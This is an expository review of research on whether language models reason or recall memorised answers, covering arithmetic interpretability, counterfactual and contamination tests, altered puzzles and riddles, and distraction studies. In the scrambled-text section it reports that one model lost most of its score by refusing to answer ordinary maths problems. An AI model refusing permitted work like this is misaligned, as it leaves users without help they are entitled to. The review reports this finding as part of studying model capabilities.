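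Among the five readings of repetition, a patchwork of partial rules falls between a stored answer and a procedure. It works on sums the model has never seen and in contexts that don't look like sums, which neither recitation nor a solution template can explain. But unlike a procedure, it isn't guaranteed to cover every case. A model that relies on such rules would probably be right most of the time and fail in places that seem odd to a person.

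Llama-3.1-8B fits this description. It gets 98% of sums of numbers below 100 right, so a short test of ordinary sums could hardly distinguish its patchwork from a procedure. But it is right only 82% of the time when asked which month comes a given number of months after another, up to a year ahead. Most of its errors on such questions about months, weekdays and hours occur when the answer passes the end of the cycle, as in "two months after December". Even when it named the wrong month, Feucht and colleagues recovered the correct sum from inside the network in 63% of their tests. The model also can't do arithmetic modulo 12 when asked directly, although turning 14 into February is equivalent to reducing 14 modulo 12.

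### Do recall and reasoning use separate parts of the network?

Three studies from 2025 compared recall with reasoning inside networks. They reached different conclusions, largely because they studied different kinds of recall.

Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, report that recall and reasoning are fairly cleanly separated in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Disabling the parts they associated with recall lowered accuracy by 15% on factual questions and 2% on reasoning questions. Disabling the parts they associated with reasoning lowered it by 3% on factual questions and 14% on reasoning questions. This is weak evidence, because the study used only 60 questions and some of the reasoning questions contained their own answers. One states that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, then asks which continent Paris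 is in, so a model could answer by copying. They also conclude that early layers handle recall and later ones reasoning, but the layers they list as consistently specialised in reasoning are 1, 2 and 18 out of 28.

Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, found much more overlap. They trained small transformers from scratch on four-digit sums and gave 5% of the training examples wrong answers, which a model can learn only by memorising them. For example, the data gave 3012 + 2473 as 7143 instead of 5485.

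The network first learned to add, and for a while it gave correct answers even to the mislabelled sums, although it had never seen those answers. It memorised the wrong answers later, which is the reverse of the order in grokking. Even then, it still calculated the correct sums. When Du and colleagues read off the first digit of the answer partway through the network, it matched the correct sum about half the time and the memorised answer only about a tenth of the time. The wrong digit replaced the correct one in the final layer.

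The memorised answers were small exceptions to existing rules. One neuron was active for sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. The correct answer to 3536 + 4028 is 7564, but the training data gave 6108. As the network memorised this wrong answer, the neuron's activation for that problem fell from 2.07 to 0.18, while its overall pattern stayed much the same. When the researchers restored the neurons' earlier activations, the network lost most of its memorised answers but could still add.

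Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, studied a full language model, OLMo-2 7B, and passages it could recite word for word. They examined how the average error on ordinary text curves as the parameters move in different directions. Moving along a direction soon raises the average error if many texts depend on it, but barely changes the average if only a few do. Merullo and colleagues removed the low-curvature directions from parts of three MLP layers and tested what the model could still do.

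| Task | Performance kept after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |

They picked the layers partly by how well the edit suppressed recitation, so the low figure for memorised passages is expected. The differences between the other tasks are more informative. The edit barely affected reasoning but made the model worse at recalling facts, especially rare ones.

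These results are compatible with those of Du and colleagues. A small network that can already add can easily memorise a wrong sum by adjusting its calculation slightly. A large model has no such calculation to adjust for a passage of prose, so it may store the passage in directions it uses for little else.

Arithmetic is hard to classify as either memorised or calculated. One problem asks for the total number of sheep when Seattle has 20, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. Before the edit, the model worked out 80 and 160 and gave the total as 260. Afterwards it wrote the same steps, including "20 + 80 + 160", but gave the total as 220. Merullo and colleagues leave open whether the model had memorised such sums or whether exact calculation depends on narrowly used directions. Partial rules would fit the second explanation, since a rule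 for sums ending in 5 is of little use in most text.

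## Do learned methods hold up on problems unlike the training examples?

The partial rules inside Llama-3.1-8B work for most small sums but often fail when a count of months runs past December. Researchers can also look for such limits without examining the network's internals, by changing a problem so that a remembered answer no longer helps but the right method still does. The strongest models of 2026 handle most such changes, while smaller models lose much more accuracy. Even the strongest models sometimes fail at a task they usually get right.

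### Changing the problem but keeping the method

In ordinary base 10, 27 + 62 is 89. In base 9, each column counts groups of nine instead of ten, and the only digits are 0 to 8. Column addition works as usual, except that the carry happens at nine:

1. In the right-hand column, 7 + 2 makes nine, so write 0 and carry 1.
2. In the next column, 2 + 6 + 1 also makes nine, so write 0 and carry 1.
3. The carried 1 goes in front, which gives 100.

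The wrong answers are informative too. A model that answers 89 has added in base 10, so its method didn't transfer. A model that answers 80 has used the right procedure for base 9 but failed to carry. A test score counts both as one wrong answer, although only the first suggests that the model is limited to the kind of addition it was trained on.

A third possibility is that the model hasn't learned what base 9 is. A fair test therefore includes an easy control question, such as which number comes after 28 in base 9 (30).

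In 2023, Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues built a set of "counterfactual" tasks on this principle, including arithmetic in unusual bases. GPT-4 and other models of the time did much worse on these than on the standard versions, though they didn't fail completely. A year later, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple made a gentler test, GSM-Symbolic. They turned 100 school word problems into templates and filled in new names and numbers. Scores varied between versions of the same problem and tended to fall when the numbers changed.

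When a familiar problem has new numbers, a model can't recite the answer, but it can still follow a solution template. In base 9, the usual base-10 steps give a wrong answer, so the model has to adapt them.

### The fourth problem and the 10,001st

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes test-data contamination, which lets a model recite the answers, from task contamination, in which the training data contains other examples of the same task. In its hypothetical example, one model has seen 3 school word problems and another has seen 10,000. The first may have to work out how to solve its fourth problem, while the second can solve its 10,001st by continuing a familiar pattern, which the paper compares to muscle memory.

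Changing the names and numbers in a problem addresses test-data contamination but not task contamination. Every problem in GSM-Symbolic is still a school word problem, and current models have probably been trained on a great many of those.

Practice doesn't rule out a sound method, however. A bookkeeper who has added 10,000 columns of figures adds the next one without thinking, but still follows a correct procedure. Similarly, when a model solves a kind of problem it has seen thousands of times, its success shows little about whether it could work out an unfamiliar kind, but it may still have a procedure for the familiar one.

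It is hard to measure how much contamination raises scores. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) found that models did worse on the 2025 AIME competition than on the 2024 one, although people did better in 2025. One explanation is that the training data included the 2024 problems.

Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, looked for contamination directly by searching the web for 513 questions from the knowledge test MMLU. They found 13.8% of them online with similar wording and the correct answer. On 100 other questions, the average accuracy of six models fell from 61.5% to 54.5% when the questions were reworded to refer to things indirectly. This second result deserves little weight because DeepSeek-R1 got only 29% of the original questions right, barely more than the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests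 an error in running or scoring the test. Indirect wording can also make a question harder for anyone.

### Letter puzzles with known training data

Researchers can know exactly what a model has seen if they write all of its training data themselves. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch to apply two main operations to strings of letters. "Rotate" moves each letter 13 places through the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. "Shift" moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. A typical problem requires two operations in a row, and the model writes the intermediate string as its chain of thought before giving the final one.

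The models solved every problem that used combinations from the training data, but only 0.01% of those that combined familiar operations in new ways. They solved none of the problems that included an operation missing from the training data, as expected, since a model can't learn what "shift" means from data that never includes it.

The results for the separate steps show how the models went wrong.

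| Trained on | Tested on | Intermediate string right | Final string right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate–rotate, rotate–shift, shift–rotate | Shift–shift | 100% | 0.01% |
| Rotate–shift, shift–rotate, shift–shift | Rotate–rotate | 100% | 0.01% |
| Rotate–shift | Shift–rotate | 0% | 100% |
| Shift–rotate | Rotate–shift | 0% | 100% |

Suppose a model has only learned to rotate and then shift, and is asked to shift APPLE and then rotate it. It rotates first, as it did in training, and writes NCCYR, which is the wrong intermediate string. It then shifts this to get CCYRN, which is the right answer because the order of these two operations doesn't matter. In the first two rows of the table, the models do the first step correctly and then seem to continue with the second step of a combination they know. A model that follows a solution template behaves this way, writing steps that look like reasoning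 but belong to another problem.

Changes of length caused similar failures. Models trained on four-letter strings failed on strings of three or five letters, and tended to add or drop letters to match the training length. Models trained only on problems with a certain number of steps failed when that number changed. Stray, missing or altered tokens also hurt performance, most of all in the string or the names of the operations. Some of those changes alter the problem as well as its format, so their effects are harder to interpret.

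Zhao and colleagues support their case with a theorem:

test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ + a term that shrinks with more training data

Here B is the largest error possible, and Δ measures the distribution shift, from 0 if the test problems are like the training problems to 1 if the two have nothing in common. When Δ is 1, the right-hand side is at least 2B. Since no error can exceed B, the theorem is then consistent with anything from complete failure to getting everything right, so the only evidence for failure comes from the experiments.

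Size doesn't seem to be the main problem in applying results from such models to large ones. The models Zhao and colleagues trained from scratch ranged from 62,000 to 3 billion parameters and behaved much alike, and LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B showed similar trends after further training on the puzzles. The narrowness of the training matters more. Two operations make only four possible pairs, and a model trained on three of them can fit its data perfectly with three fixed routines, so training does little to make it learn each operation separately. A commercial model has been trained on far more operations in far more combinations, so a separate routine for each combination would be a much worse way to fit its data.

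One of their own results also suggests that the models had learned something reusable. When the new kind of problem made up 0.015% of the data in a round of further training, the models quickly learned to solve it. That seems far too few examples to cover the possible strings, so the models must have built on operations they had already learned. Zhao and colleagues see the result as more evidence that models need something close to the test in their training data, which is compatible with this reading.

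### Towers of Hanoi and impossible river crossings

Shojaee and colleagues gave models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 four puzzles, making each puzzle longer while keeping its rules the same, with 25 attempts at each size. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, the solver must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing any disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

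Models without a long chain of thought did as well as reasoning models, or better, on small puzzles. Reasoning models did better on medium ones, and neither kind solved any of the large ones. As the puzzles neared the size at which the reasoning models failed completely, those models began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their length limit. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general methods for planning.

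Critics soon made two objections. The first was that the output limit, 64,000 tokens for most of the models, was too low for the larger towers. If each move takes about ten tokens, a solution for 12 disks needs about 41,000 tokens and one for 13 disks about 82,000. A model that applied the method perfectly would therefore fail with 13 disks. The limit can't explain failures on smaller towers, or why the models wrote less while still well below it.

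The second objection concerned a puzzle in which pairs of actors and agents cross a river, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. For more than three pairs, the boat held three people, which makes the puzzle impossible to solve with six or more pairs. The critics pointed out that the tests included these impossible cases, and that the models scored zero for not solving them.

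Long puzzles also make it hard to tell whether a model lacks a method or makes occasional mistakes in carrying it out. A model that knows the Tower of Hanoi procedure and has a 99.9% chance of making each move correctly, but never notices its mistakes, can still fail a long puzzle.

| Disks | Moves | Chance of no mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 88% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

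The scores collapse even though the method stays the same and the model never gets worse at making a move. Shojaee and colleagues also found that giving models the algorithm didn't help. They present this as a weakness in exact computation. It is also what we would expect if the models already had the method but couldn't carry it out for long enough. That explanation doesn't account for why the models wrote less on harder puzzles, which looks more like quitting early.

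These were models from early 2025. Newer ones do very well on at least one test designed to be unfamiliar. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model in interactive environments where it must work out the rules, and *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a 2026 model, reports a score of 99.9%. That is good evidence that a model can cope with new rules, though doing so is a different skill from making thousands of moves without a mistake.

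### Scrambled text

In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) altered the text of the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems in 13 ways without changing the mathematics. For example, they reversed the letters of every word, mixed two problems together word by word, or wrote the text up and down the columns of a grid. Where a change needed explaining, the prompt described it, so the model had to decode the problem and then solve it.

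On average, GPT-5.4 lost only 3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 8%. Open models lost up to 54%. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mostly because it refused to answer, so its result shows little about its mathematical ability.

The open models' losses may also come mainly from difficulty decoding the text rather than from the mathematics. All the models coped fairly well with swapped words, and the open ones did worst when the text was broken into single characters. Gemini solved 99% of the 2024 problems when the text ran back and forth along rows, but 65% when it ran up and down columns. Qwen3, an open model with 30 billion parameters, fell from 16% to about 1%. A model reads tokens in sequence, so neighbouring letters in a column are far apart in its input. The test also counted an answer as wrong if it ran past 32,000 tokens, which penalises slow decoding.

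In another experiment, Golikov and colleagues gave models several ordinary problems in one prompt and scored only the last. The open models, with 7 to 120 billion parameters, did worse on the last problem when others came before it. The problem itself was the same, so the models had the method but used it less reliably.

### Real and invented facts

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* makes problems harder to read, and the effect of this is hard to separate from the effect of making them unfamiliar. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) tried to change only how familiar the content was. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics, such as the Apollo programme, and wrote 12 questions about each. They then replaced the names, dates and numbers with invented ones, ten times per article. Rules kept the new versions consistent, so that parts still added up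 to their totals and events stayed in order.

The text contains everything a model needs to answer all but some trick questions, so a model that reasons only from the text should do equally well on both versions. On reasoning questions whose answers changed along with the facts, all nine models did worse on the invented version, by 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points. (The 15.7% drop mentioned in the paper's abstract is the largest for any one model on any one type of question.) On reasoning questions whose answers stayed the same, only three models did clearly worse.

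When models got invented reasoning questions wrong, they gave the real answer in only 1.0% to 3.2% of cases. The most obvious explanation, that they skip the reasoning and recall the real answer, can therefore account for few of these failures.

Familiarity must help in some other way, perhaps partly by making the text easier to read. The models also scored 1.9 to 9.3 points lower on invented text than on real text when the answer was stated outright, and finding such answers takes little reasoning. Longer reasoning didn't remove the difference. A version of OLMo 3 that writes a chain of thought beat the ordinary version by 15.0 points on reasoning questions about real text and by 12.6 points on those about invented text.

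These losses are small compared with the accuracy the models kept. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the nine, got 95.7% of all questions right with real facts and 92.3% with invented ones. A model that depended on remembering the facts would have done far worse with the invented ones. Still, its error rate rose from 4.3% to 7.7%, which would matter to someone who uses it to read documents about an obscure company.

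### New calculations in physics

Using invented names in a problem does not change the steps of its solution. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from theoretical physicists, many of which required changes to the steps as well. A world expert would typically need about a day or less to solve one. A common way to create a problem was to change a calculation from a recent paper so that the published answer no longer applied.

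One problem adapts a paper about black holes in five-dimensional spacetime to four dimensions. A solver has to rework the equations, then write a program to solve them that handles the points where the equations break down. Two of the weaker models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, used the paper's five-dimensional formulas unchanged. Both had learned or found a relevant solution but didn't adapt it, much like the model that answers 89 in base 9.

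GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 problems right with web search and 46 without it. The one it failed with web search gave a curve and asked for an equation that would produce it, and no other model solved it either. Chandra and colleagues first marked several more of its answers wrong, but the errors turned out to be in the experts' solutions.

The result without web search shows that recall and reasoning can work closely together. Many of the problems depend on detailed formulas that the prompt didn't supply, and Chandra and colleagues infer that the models have memorised much of the physics literature. Astra apparently recalled the formulas and then adapted them correctly to a case that nobody had published.

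Chandra and colleagues ran each test once, so a difference of three problems could be chance. They also can't rule out that some solutions leaked, because some contributors had used AI tools to work them out. The problems require known techniques, so they don't show whether a model can solve an open research problem.

A smaller set of results supports the same conclusion. *PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 63 problems that ask for a published result and 43 that change the theoretical conditions. Scores ranged from 49% to 68% on the published results and from 19% to 74% on the changed conditions, where the models had no outside sources. The two sets contain different problems, so the comparison is rough, but changing the conditions seems to widen the gap between strong and weak models rather than lower the top score.

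Low scores in physics can also result from flawed tests. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues had experts re-grade models' answers, and they report that some evaluations are broken and that models have nearly solved leading benchmarks.

### Getting it right every time

A model that can do a research calculation may still miscount the coffee mugs in a picture. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 544 questions that are easy for most people. They are grouped into families of four, each with an original question and three variants that need the same skill but differ in names, order or layout. The models answered every question six times without tools.

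The strictest score is the chance of getting everything right in four attempts at each of a family's four questions, or 16 answers in all. If a model answered a question correctly c times out of six, the chance that four of those attempts, picked at random, are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from c. This gives 1 for six correct answers, 1/3 for five and 1/15 for four. The family's score is the product of these numbers for its four questions, so a single wrong answer out of 24 can cut it to a third.

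The five best models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right but averaged 86% on the strict score. Some drop is inevitable when a single wrong answer out of 16 counts as a failure. A model that was right 97% of the time, with its mistakes spread at random, would get all 16 right in only 61% of cases. The real models did better because their mistakes were concentrated in a few questions.

The 12 best models each had trouble with just one of the four questions in 61% to 85% of the families where they failed any, and got the other three right all six times. A model that lacked the method shouldn't have been able to do the other three, so the method usually transferred to the variants.

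Chance alone doesn't explain the failures. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. That variant accounted for 78 failed attempts, and the other three together for 11. Something in its details made it harder for most models, although reviewers had checked that all four variants followed the same logic. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall on the strict score came from questions that a model got wrong on every attempt, and half from questions it got right on only some attempts.

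Misread images caused 73% of the wrong answers. On the problem families about mathematics and symbols, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 98.3% even on the strict score. Written reasoning helped much more with these families than with images. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high reasoning effort, its strict score rose from 55% to 98% on mathematics and symbols, but only from 67% to 70% on images. This suggests that the model could already do the mathematical tasks, and that writing out more steps made it more reliable.

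Some failures were plainly errors in execution. Kelly and colleagues counted 132 failures in which a model made a mistake while following a simple procedure on text, nearly all by small models. In 42 of these, the model worked out the right result step by step and then gave a different final answer.

The test exaggerates how often models fail at easy things, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. Individual people got 91% of the original questions right, a lower rate than the best models achieved on single attempts. Nobody tested whether people stay consistent over 16 answers.

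About 8% of the wrong answers look more like the base-10 answer to a base-9 sum. In these, the model accepted a false premise or answered a better-known question than the one it was asked, such as the standard version of an altered riddle.

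## Why do models confidently apply a familiar solution where it does not fit?

Some of the wrong answers on *Humanity's First Exam* would have been correct for a better-known question. Other researchers have tried to provoke this mistake by editing famous puzzles so that the old solution no longer applies. Many models still give the old solution, even when the edited puzzle is trivial. People do something similar after enough practice. A model can make this mistake in at least three ways: by recalling the old answer, choosing the wrong method, or following a prominent detail that doesn't settle the question.

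### The water jars

In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins published experiments in which people had to measure out water using three jars, A, B and C. In one problem the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units, and the goal is 100. The solution is to fill B, then pour from it into A once and into C twice:

B − A − 2C = 127 − 21 − 6 = 100

After five practice problems with this solution, people got problems that also had a shorter one. For example, with jars of 23, 49 and 3 and a goal of 20, the long solution works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3), but so does filling the 23 jar and pouring from it into the 3 jar (23 − 3). Most people kept using the long solution, while nearly everyone in a control group that had skipped the practice found the short one.

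Psychologists call this a mental set. In *Einstellung defused*, Vallée-Tourangeau, Euden and Hearn describe it as applying a familiar strategy to new problems that have simpler solutions. Practice seems to strengthen it. In *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, Crooks and McNeil varied the number of practice problems and found that people who practiced more did worse afterwards. A warning can help. According to Futility Closet's *The Einstellung Effect* (2022), more than half of the people Luchins told "Don't be blind" found the short solution.

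On those problems the old formula only wastes time. Luchins also included a problem where it fails, with jars of 28, 76 and 3 and a goal of 25. The formula gives 42, while A − C gives 25. In one experiment with schoolchildren, 58% failed this problem under ordinary conditions. When the experimenters timed the test and said it would affect grades, 95 of 98 failed.

A wrong answer to this last problem can show whether someone applied the old method to the new numbers, which gives 42 units, or recalled an old answer, which gives 100. The same distinction is useful for language models.

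### Famous puzzles made trivial

Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, took 97 well-known puzzles and changed each one as little as possible to make its answer obvious. They call the results "unpuzzles".

One of the originals is about 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour? They can't, and the proof takes some thought:

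1. Divided by 3, the three counts leave remainders of 1, 0 and 2.
2. A meeting takes one away from two of the counts and adds two to the third. Either change lowers the remainder by one, with 0 going round to 2.
3. All three remainders therefore move together and always stay different from each other.
4. If all the chameleons were the same colour, the other two counts would both be 0 and would have the same remainder, which is impossible.

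The unpuzzle changes 13 to 15. Each purple chameleon can now meet a yellow one, and they all turn maroon.

Malek and colleagues had people grade the models' answers. For eight of the ten models, they also counted how often a wrong answer came with a solution nearly identical to the original puzzle's.

| Model | Famous puzzle | Trivial version | Gap (points) | Old solution given (of 97) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
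| o3 | 87.6% | 74.2% | 13.4 | – |
| o1 | 86.7% | 59.8% | 26.9 | 22 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 87.6% | 59.8% | 27.8 | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3% | 48.5% | 28.8 | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 62.9% | 30.9 | 20 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.0% | 34.0% | 34.0 | 25 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.9% | 27.8% | 36.1 | 26 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78.4% | 38.1% | 40.3 | 36 |
| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 19.6% | 55.7 | 31 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.4% | 17.5% | 61.9 | 40 |

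All ten models did worse on the easy version. They might simply have been bad at that kind of problem, so Malek and colleagues ran a control. They rewrote 64 of the unpuzzles in a different setting, keeping the same logic. In one, the chameleons became football fans, with 31 supporting Spurs, 31 Arsenal and 49 Chelsea, and whenever fans of two different teams meet, both switch to the third.

All nine models in this comparison did better in the new setting, by between 5 points (o3) and 19 points (GPT-4o). The football problem is no easier than the trivial chameleon problem, so if difficulty had been the obstacle, the models should have done equally badly on both. The main change was how much the text looked like a famous puzzle, so familiarity is the likelier cause.

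The control didn't close the whole gap for every model. Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from 53% to 70%, slightly above its 67% on the originals, but o1 rose from 50% to 59%, compared with 77% on the originals. Some of the remaining gap may be ordinary error. The new versions may also still have resembled the originals too closely, since the football problem keeps the "pairwise meetings" of the original.

### An old answer or an old method?

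The answer to the original chameleon puzzle is "no". o1 correctly answered "yes" to the trivial version, but its reasoning did not fit the problem. It checked remainders, found that they no longer ruled out an all-maroon ending, and concluded that such an ending was possible. That doesn't follow, because something else might have ruled it out. o1 never mentioned the obvious way to reach that ending, which is to pair off the purple and yellow chameleons.

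So o1, like the person who measures out 42 units, applied a remembered method to new numbers, which supports the solution-template reading of repetition. A model that answers "no" and repeats the original proof is closer to recitation, even if it words the proof differently. Both kinds of failure occurred on the unpuzzles, and we often can't tell them apart from the answer alone.

In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) made 149 altered versions of 25 classic puzzles. In one classic, three ants stand at the corners of a triangle, and each picks a direction at random and walks along the edge. They avoid a collision only if all go the same way, which happens in 2 of the 8 cases, so the chance of a collision is 3/4. In the altered version, all the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", so the chance is 0. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all answered 3/4.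 They could have remembered the number or worked it out by the old method.

A third possibility in this case is that the model detected the change but treated it as a slip by the writer. One response did this, explicitly interpreting the odd phrase as "randomly pick a direction". That is a reasonable way to handle a strange sentence, but it gave the wrong answer here.

Models were nearly perfect on the classic puzzles, but the six commercial models solved between 30% (GPT-4o) and 60% (o3) of the altered versions. These scores probably overstate the problem. In one altered puzzle, a dog crosses a river in heavy rain without getting any fur wet, and the expected answer is that the dog is bald. A model can fail this new trick question without recalling anything.

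A worked example in the prompt is a closer parallel to Luchins's practice problems. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested open reasoning models with up to 32 billion parameters on AIME 2025 competition problems, each preceded by a similar problem with a good solution. One example lowered accuracy by roughly 6% to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%.

In one case, the worked example forbade choosing two neighbouring items. The new problem, about a row of 16 chairs, only forbade choosing three consecutive chairs, but the model applied the stricter rule. This is another wrong method, which the model could have picked up from the example in its prompt.

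But copied steps can be correct. Wang and colleagues also criticise a model for reusing the idea that the digits 1 to 8 split into two groups that each add up to 18. The new problem asked for eight-digit numbers divisible by 22, and therefore by 11. Because the digits add up to 36, divisibility by 11 requires those in odd positions and those in even positions to add up to 18 each, so the step was correct whether or not the model had a good reason for using it.

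### Riddles without the trick

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, tested newer models and compared them with people. They took 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The usual answer is that his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so there is no puzzle to solve.

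Nine models answered every question ten times, and 100 adults answered three questions of each kind.

| | Real riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Average of nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

In about 91% of their wrong answers to altered riddles, the models looked for a trick that wasn't there. They applied a broad template that suits riddles in general, sometimes without repeating the answer to any particular riddle.

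How well a model remembered a particular riddle also mattered. Fascendini and colleagues tested recall by giving each model the first 40% of each riddle and asking it to continue word for word. An increase of one standard deviation in recall raised the odds of solving the original riddle by 43% and lowered the odds of solving the altered version by 24%. This agrees with the football control, where resemblance to a memorised text also hurt performance.

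But a model can memorise a riddle and still answer an altered version correctly. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost word for word, more than any other model in the study. Fascendini and colleagues estimate that Claude looked for a trick in 78% of its answers to altered riddles, and Gemini in only 3%. The study doesn't explain the difference.

The comparison between models and people is less fair than it looks, because few of the people seem to have known the riddles, so they had no familiar answer to suppress. Each person also saw both kinds of question and could notice that some had plain answers, while the models saw each question separately. Luchins's participants, who had practised a solution beforehand, were much less flexible.

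The models also had little opportunity to reason before answering. Fascendini and colleagues report that none of the models used extended reasoning, and the prompt asked for an answer and a one-sentence explanation.

Nearly everything written in the form of a riddle has a trick, so one could object that expecting one is sensible. Fascendini and colleagues reply that a model that relies on a question's form still isn't judging what the question requires. The objection helps explain why training would produce the habit, but the answer is still unjustified, because once the question says that the cowboy left on Monday, there is no contradiction for a trick to resolve.

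### Walk or drive?

Early in 2026, a question from a Mastodon user spread widely online. Someone wants to wash their car, and the car wash is 50 metres away. Should they walk or drive? The four chatbots the user tried all recommended walking, even though the car has to be at the car wash to be washed.

In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) put the question to Claude Sonnet 4.5 with different instructions, using a distance of 100 metres.

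| Instructions | Recommended driving |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 20 |
| Act as an expert adviser | 0 of 20 |
| Adviser, with facts about the user, including that the car is in the driveway | 6 of 20 |
| Adviser, and set out the situation, task, action and result in that order | 17 of 20 |
| Adviser, with both the facts and the four steps | 19 of 20 |

The four-step instruction added no information about the car, yet it helped much more than the facts did. Jo attributes this to the model writing down the goal before it answers, which lets the answer build on it. With the four steps alone, the model stated the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 successes, and as getting the person there in the three failures.

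The model evidently had the knowledge it needed. When Jo asked how the car would get washed if its owner walked, the model corrected its answer in 19 of the 20 plain trials, although that question more or less gives the answer away.

The chatbots probably weren't recalling an old answer, since the question was new when they first failed it. Its prominent detail is the distance, and about 70% of the failed responses treated it as a question about how far it is reasonable to walk. Ordinary advice often says to walk short distances, so a solution template for travel questions would produce the same advice here. An n-gram account fits less well, because the responses give connected reasons, such as saving fuel. The failure also bears on reasoning habits, since Sonnet 4.5 could state the goal and use it but didn't do so reliably without being told.

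This example covers only one question and one model. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) built a larger test of 1,145 questions in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*. Each question asks for help with something impossible, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or using a lighter 50 metres under water, and includes numbers that invite a calculation. A model passes only if it points out the problem and does not provide a plan.

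Of the 12 models Wu and colleagues tested, Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing 54.8% of the time. GPT-5.5 passed 45.5%, and eight models passed less than 30%. Models did worse when a question contained more numbers, as one would expect if the numbers prompted them to calculate. These figures don't estimate how often models fail in everyday use, because the researchers selected questions that had made a model fail.

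The test also mixes two kinds of failure. A model may miss that a task is impossible because a prominent detail hides the problem, or it may notice and comply with the user anyway. GLM-5.1, an open Chinese model, did the second in 44.0% of its responses.

Wu and colleagues argue that the models have the relevant common sense but fail to use it. They took compliant responses of this kind from four models and asked the models about the same facts without the surrounding task. More than 90% of the answers were correct. This is good evidence about those cases, where the models had already mentioned the problem, but weaker evidence about the responses that never mentioned it, which made up a large share of the failures.

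Claude Opus 4.6 came third on this test, with 44.5%, but last of nine on the altered riddles. The comparison is rough because the studies used different settings, but resisting a distracting detail and setting aside a familiar riddle may be partly separate skills.

### Is the model actually confident?

Models often sound confident when they answer altered puzzles, but their tone doesn't measure how confident they are. *PHANTOM RECALL* describes models as confidently reproducing old solutions, but it scores only their answers and reasoning. *The Riddle Riddle* told models to give "one definitive answer", which discouraged them from expressing doubt.

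In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) gave 38 models two versions of 60 unpublished problems in graduate-level microeconomics. One version of each problem included an irrelevant passage, typically 37 words long. Adding the passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points. Since the problems were new, the study tests distraction rather than recall of a famous puzzle.

Half of the prompts asked for a complete explanation. For these, a second model graded the reasoning as well as the answer.

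| | Original problem | With irrelevant passage |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer correct | 62.2% | 49.1% |
| Reasoning correct | 57.9% | 45.9% |
| Answer follows from the reasoning | 85.9% | 84.6% |
| Explanation given | 93.2% | 92.4% |

The answers followed from the reasoning about as often as before, but the reasoning was more often wrong, so a reader who checked only whether an explanation was consistent would have noticed almost no change. Models that reason at length by default were more accurate overall, but their accuracy fell about as much as that of the others.

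The "more confident" in the title refers to the models' ratings of difficulty. In a separate conversation, Akimitsu asked the models to rate each problem from 1 to 10 without solving it. They rated the versions with the irrelevant passage 0.18 points easier on average. If there were no real effect, a difference at least that large would turn up by chance about 7% of the time. A difficulty rating also isn't the same as confidence in a particular answer. The study shows that models can be coherent when they are wrong, but it offers only weak evidence that they are more confident.

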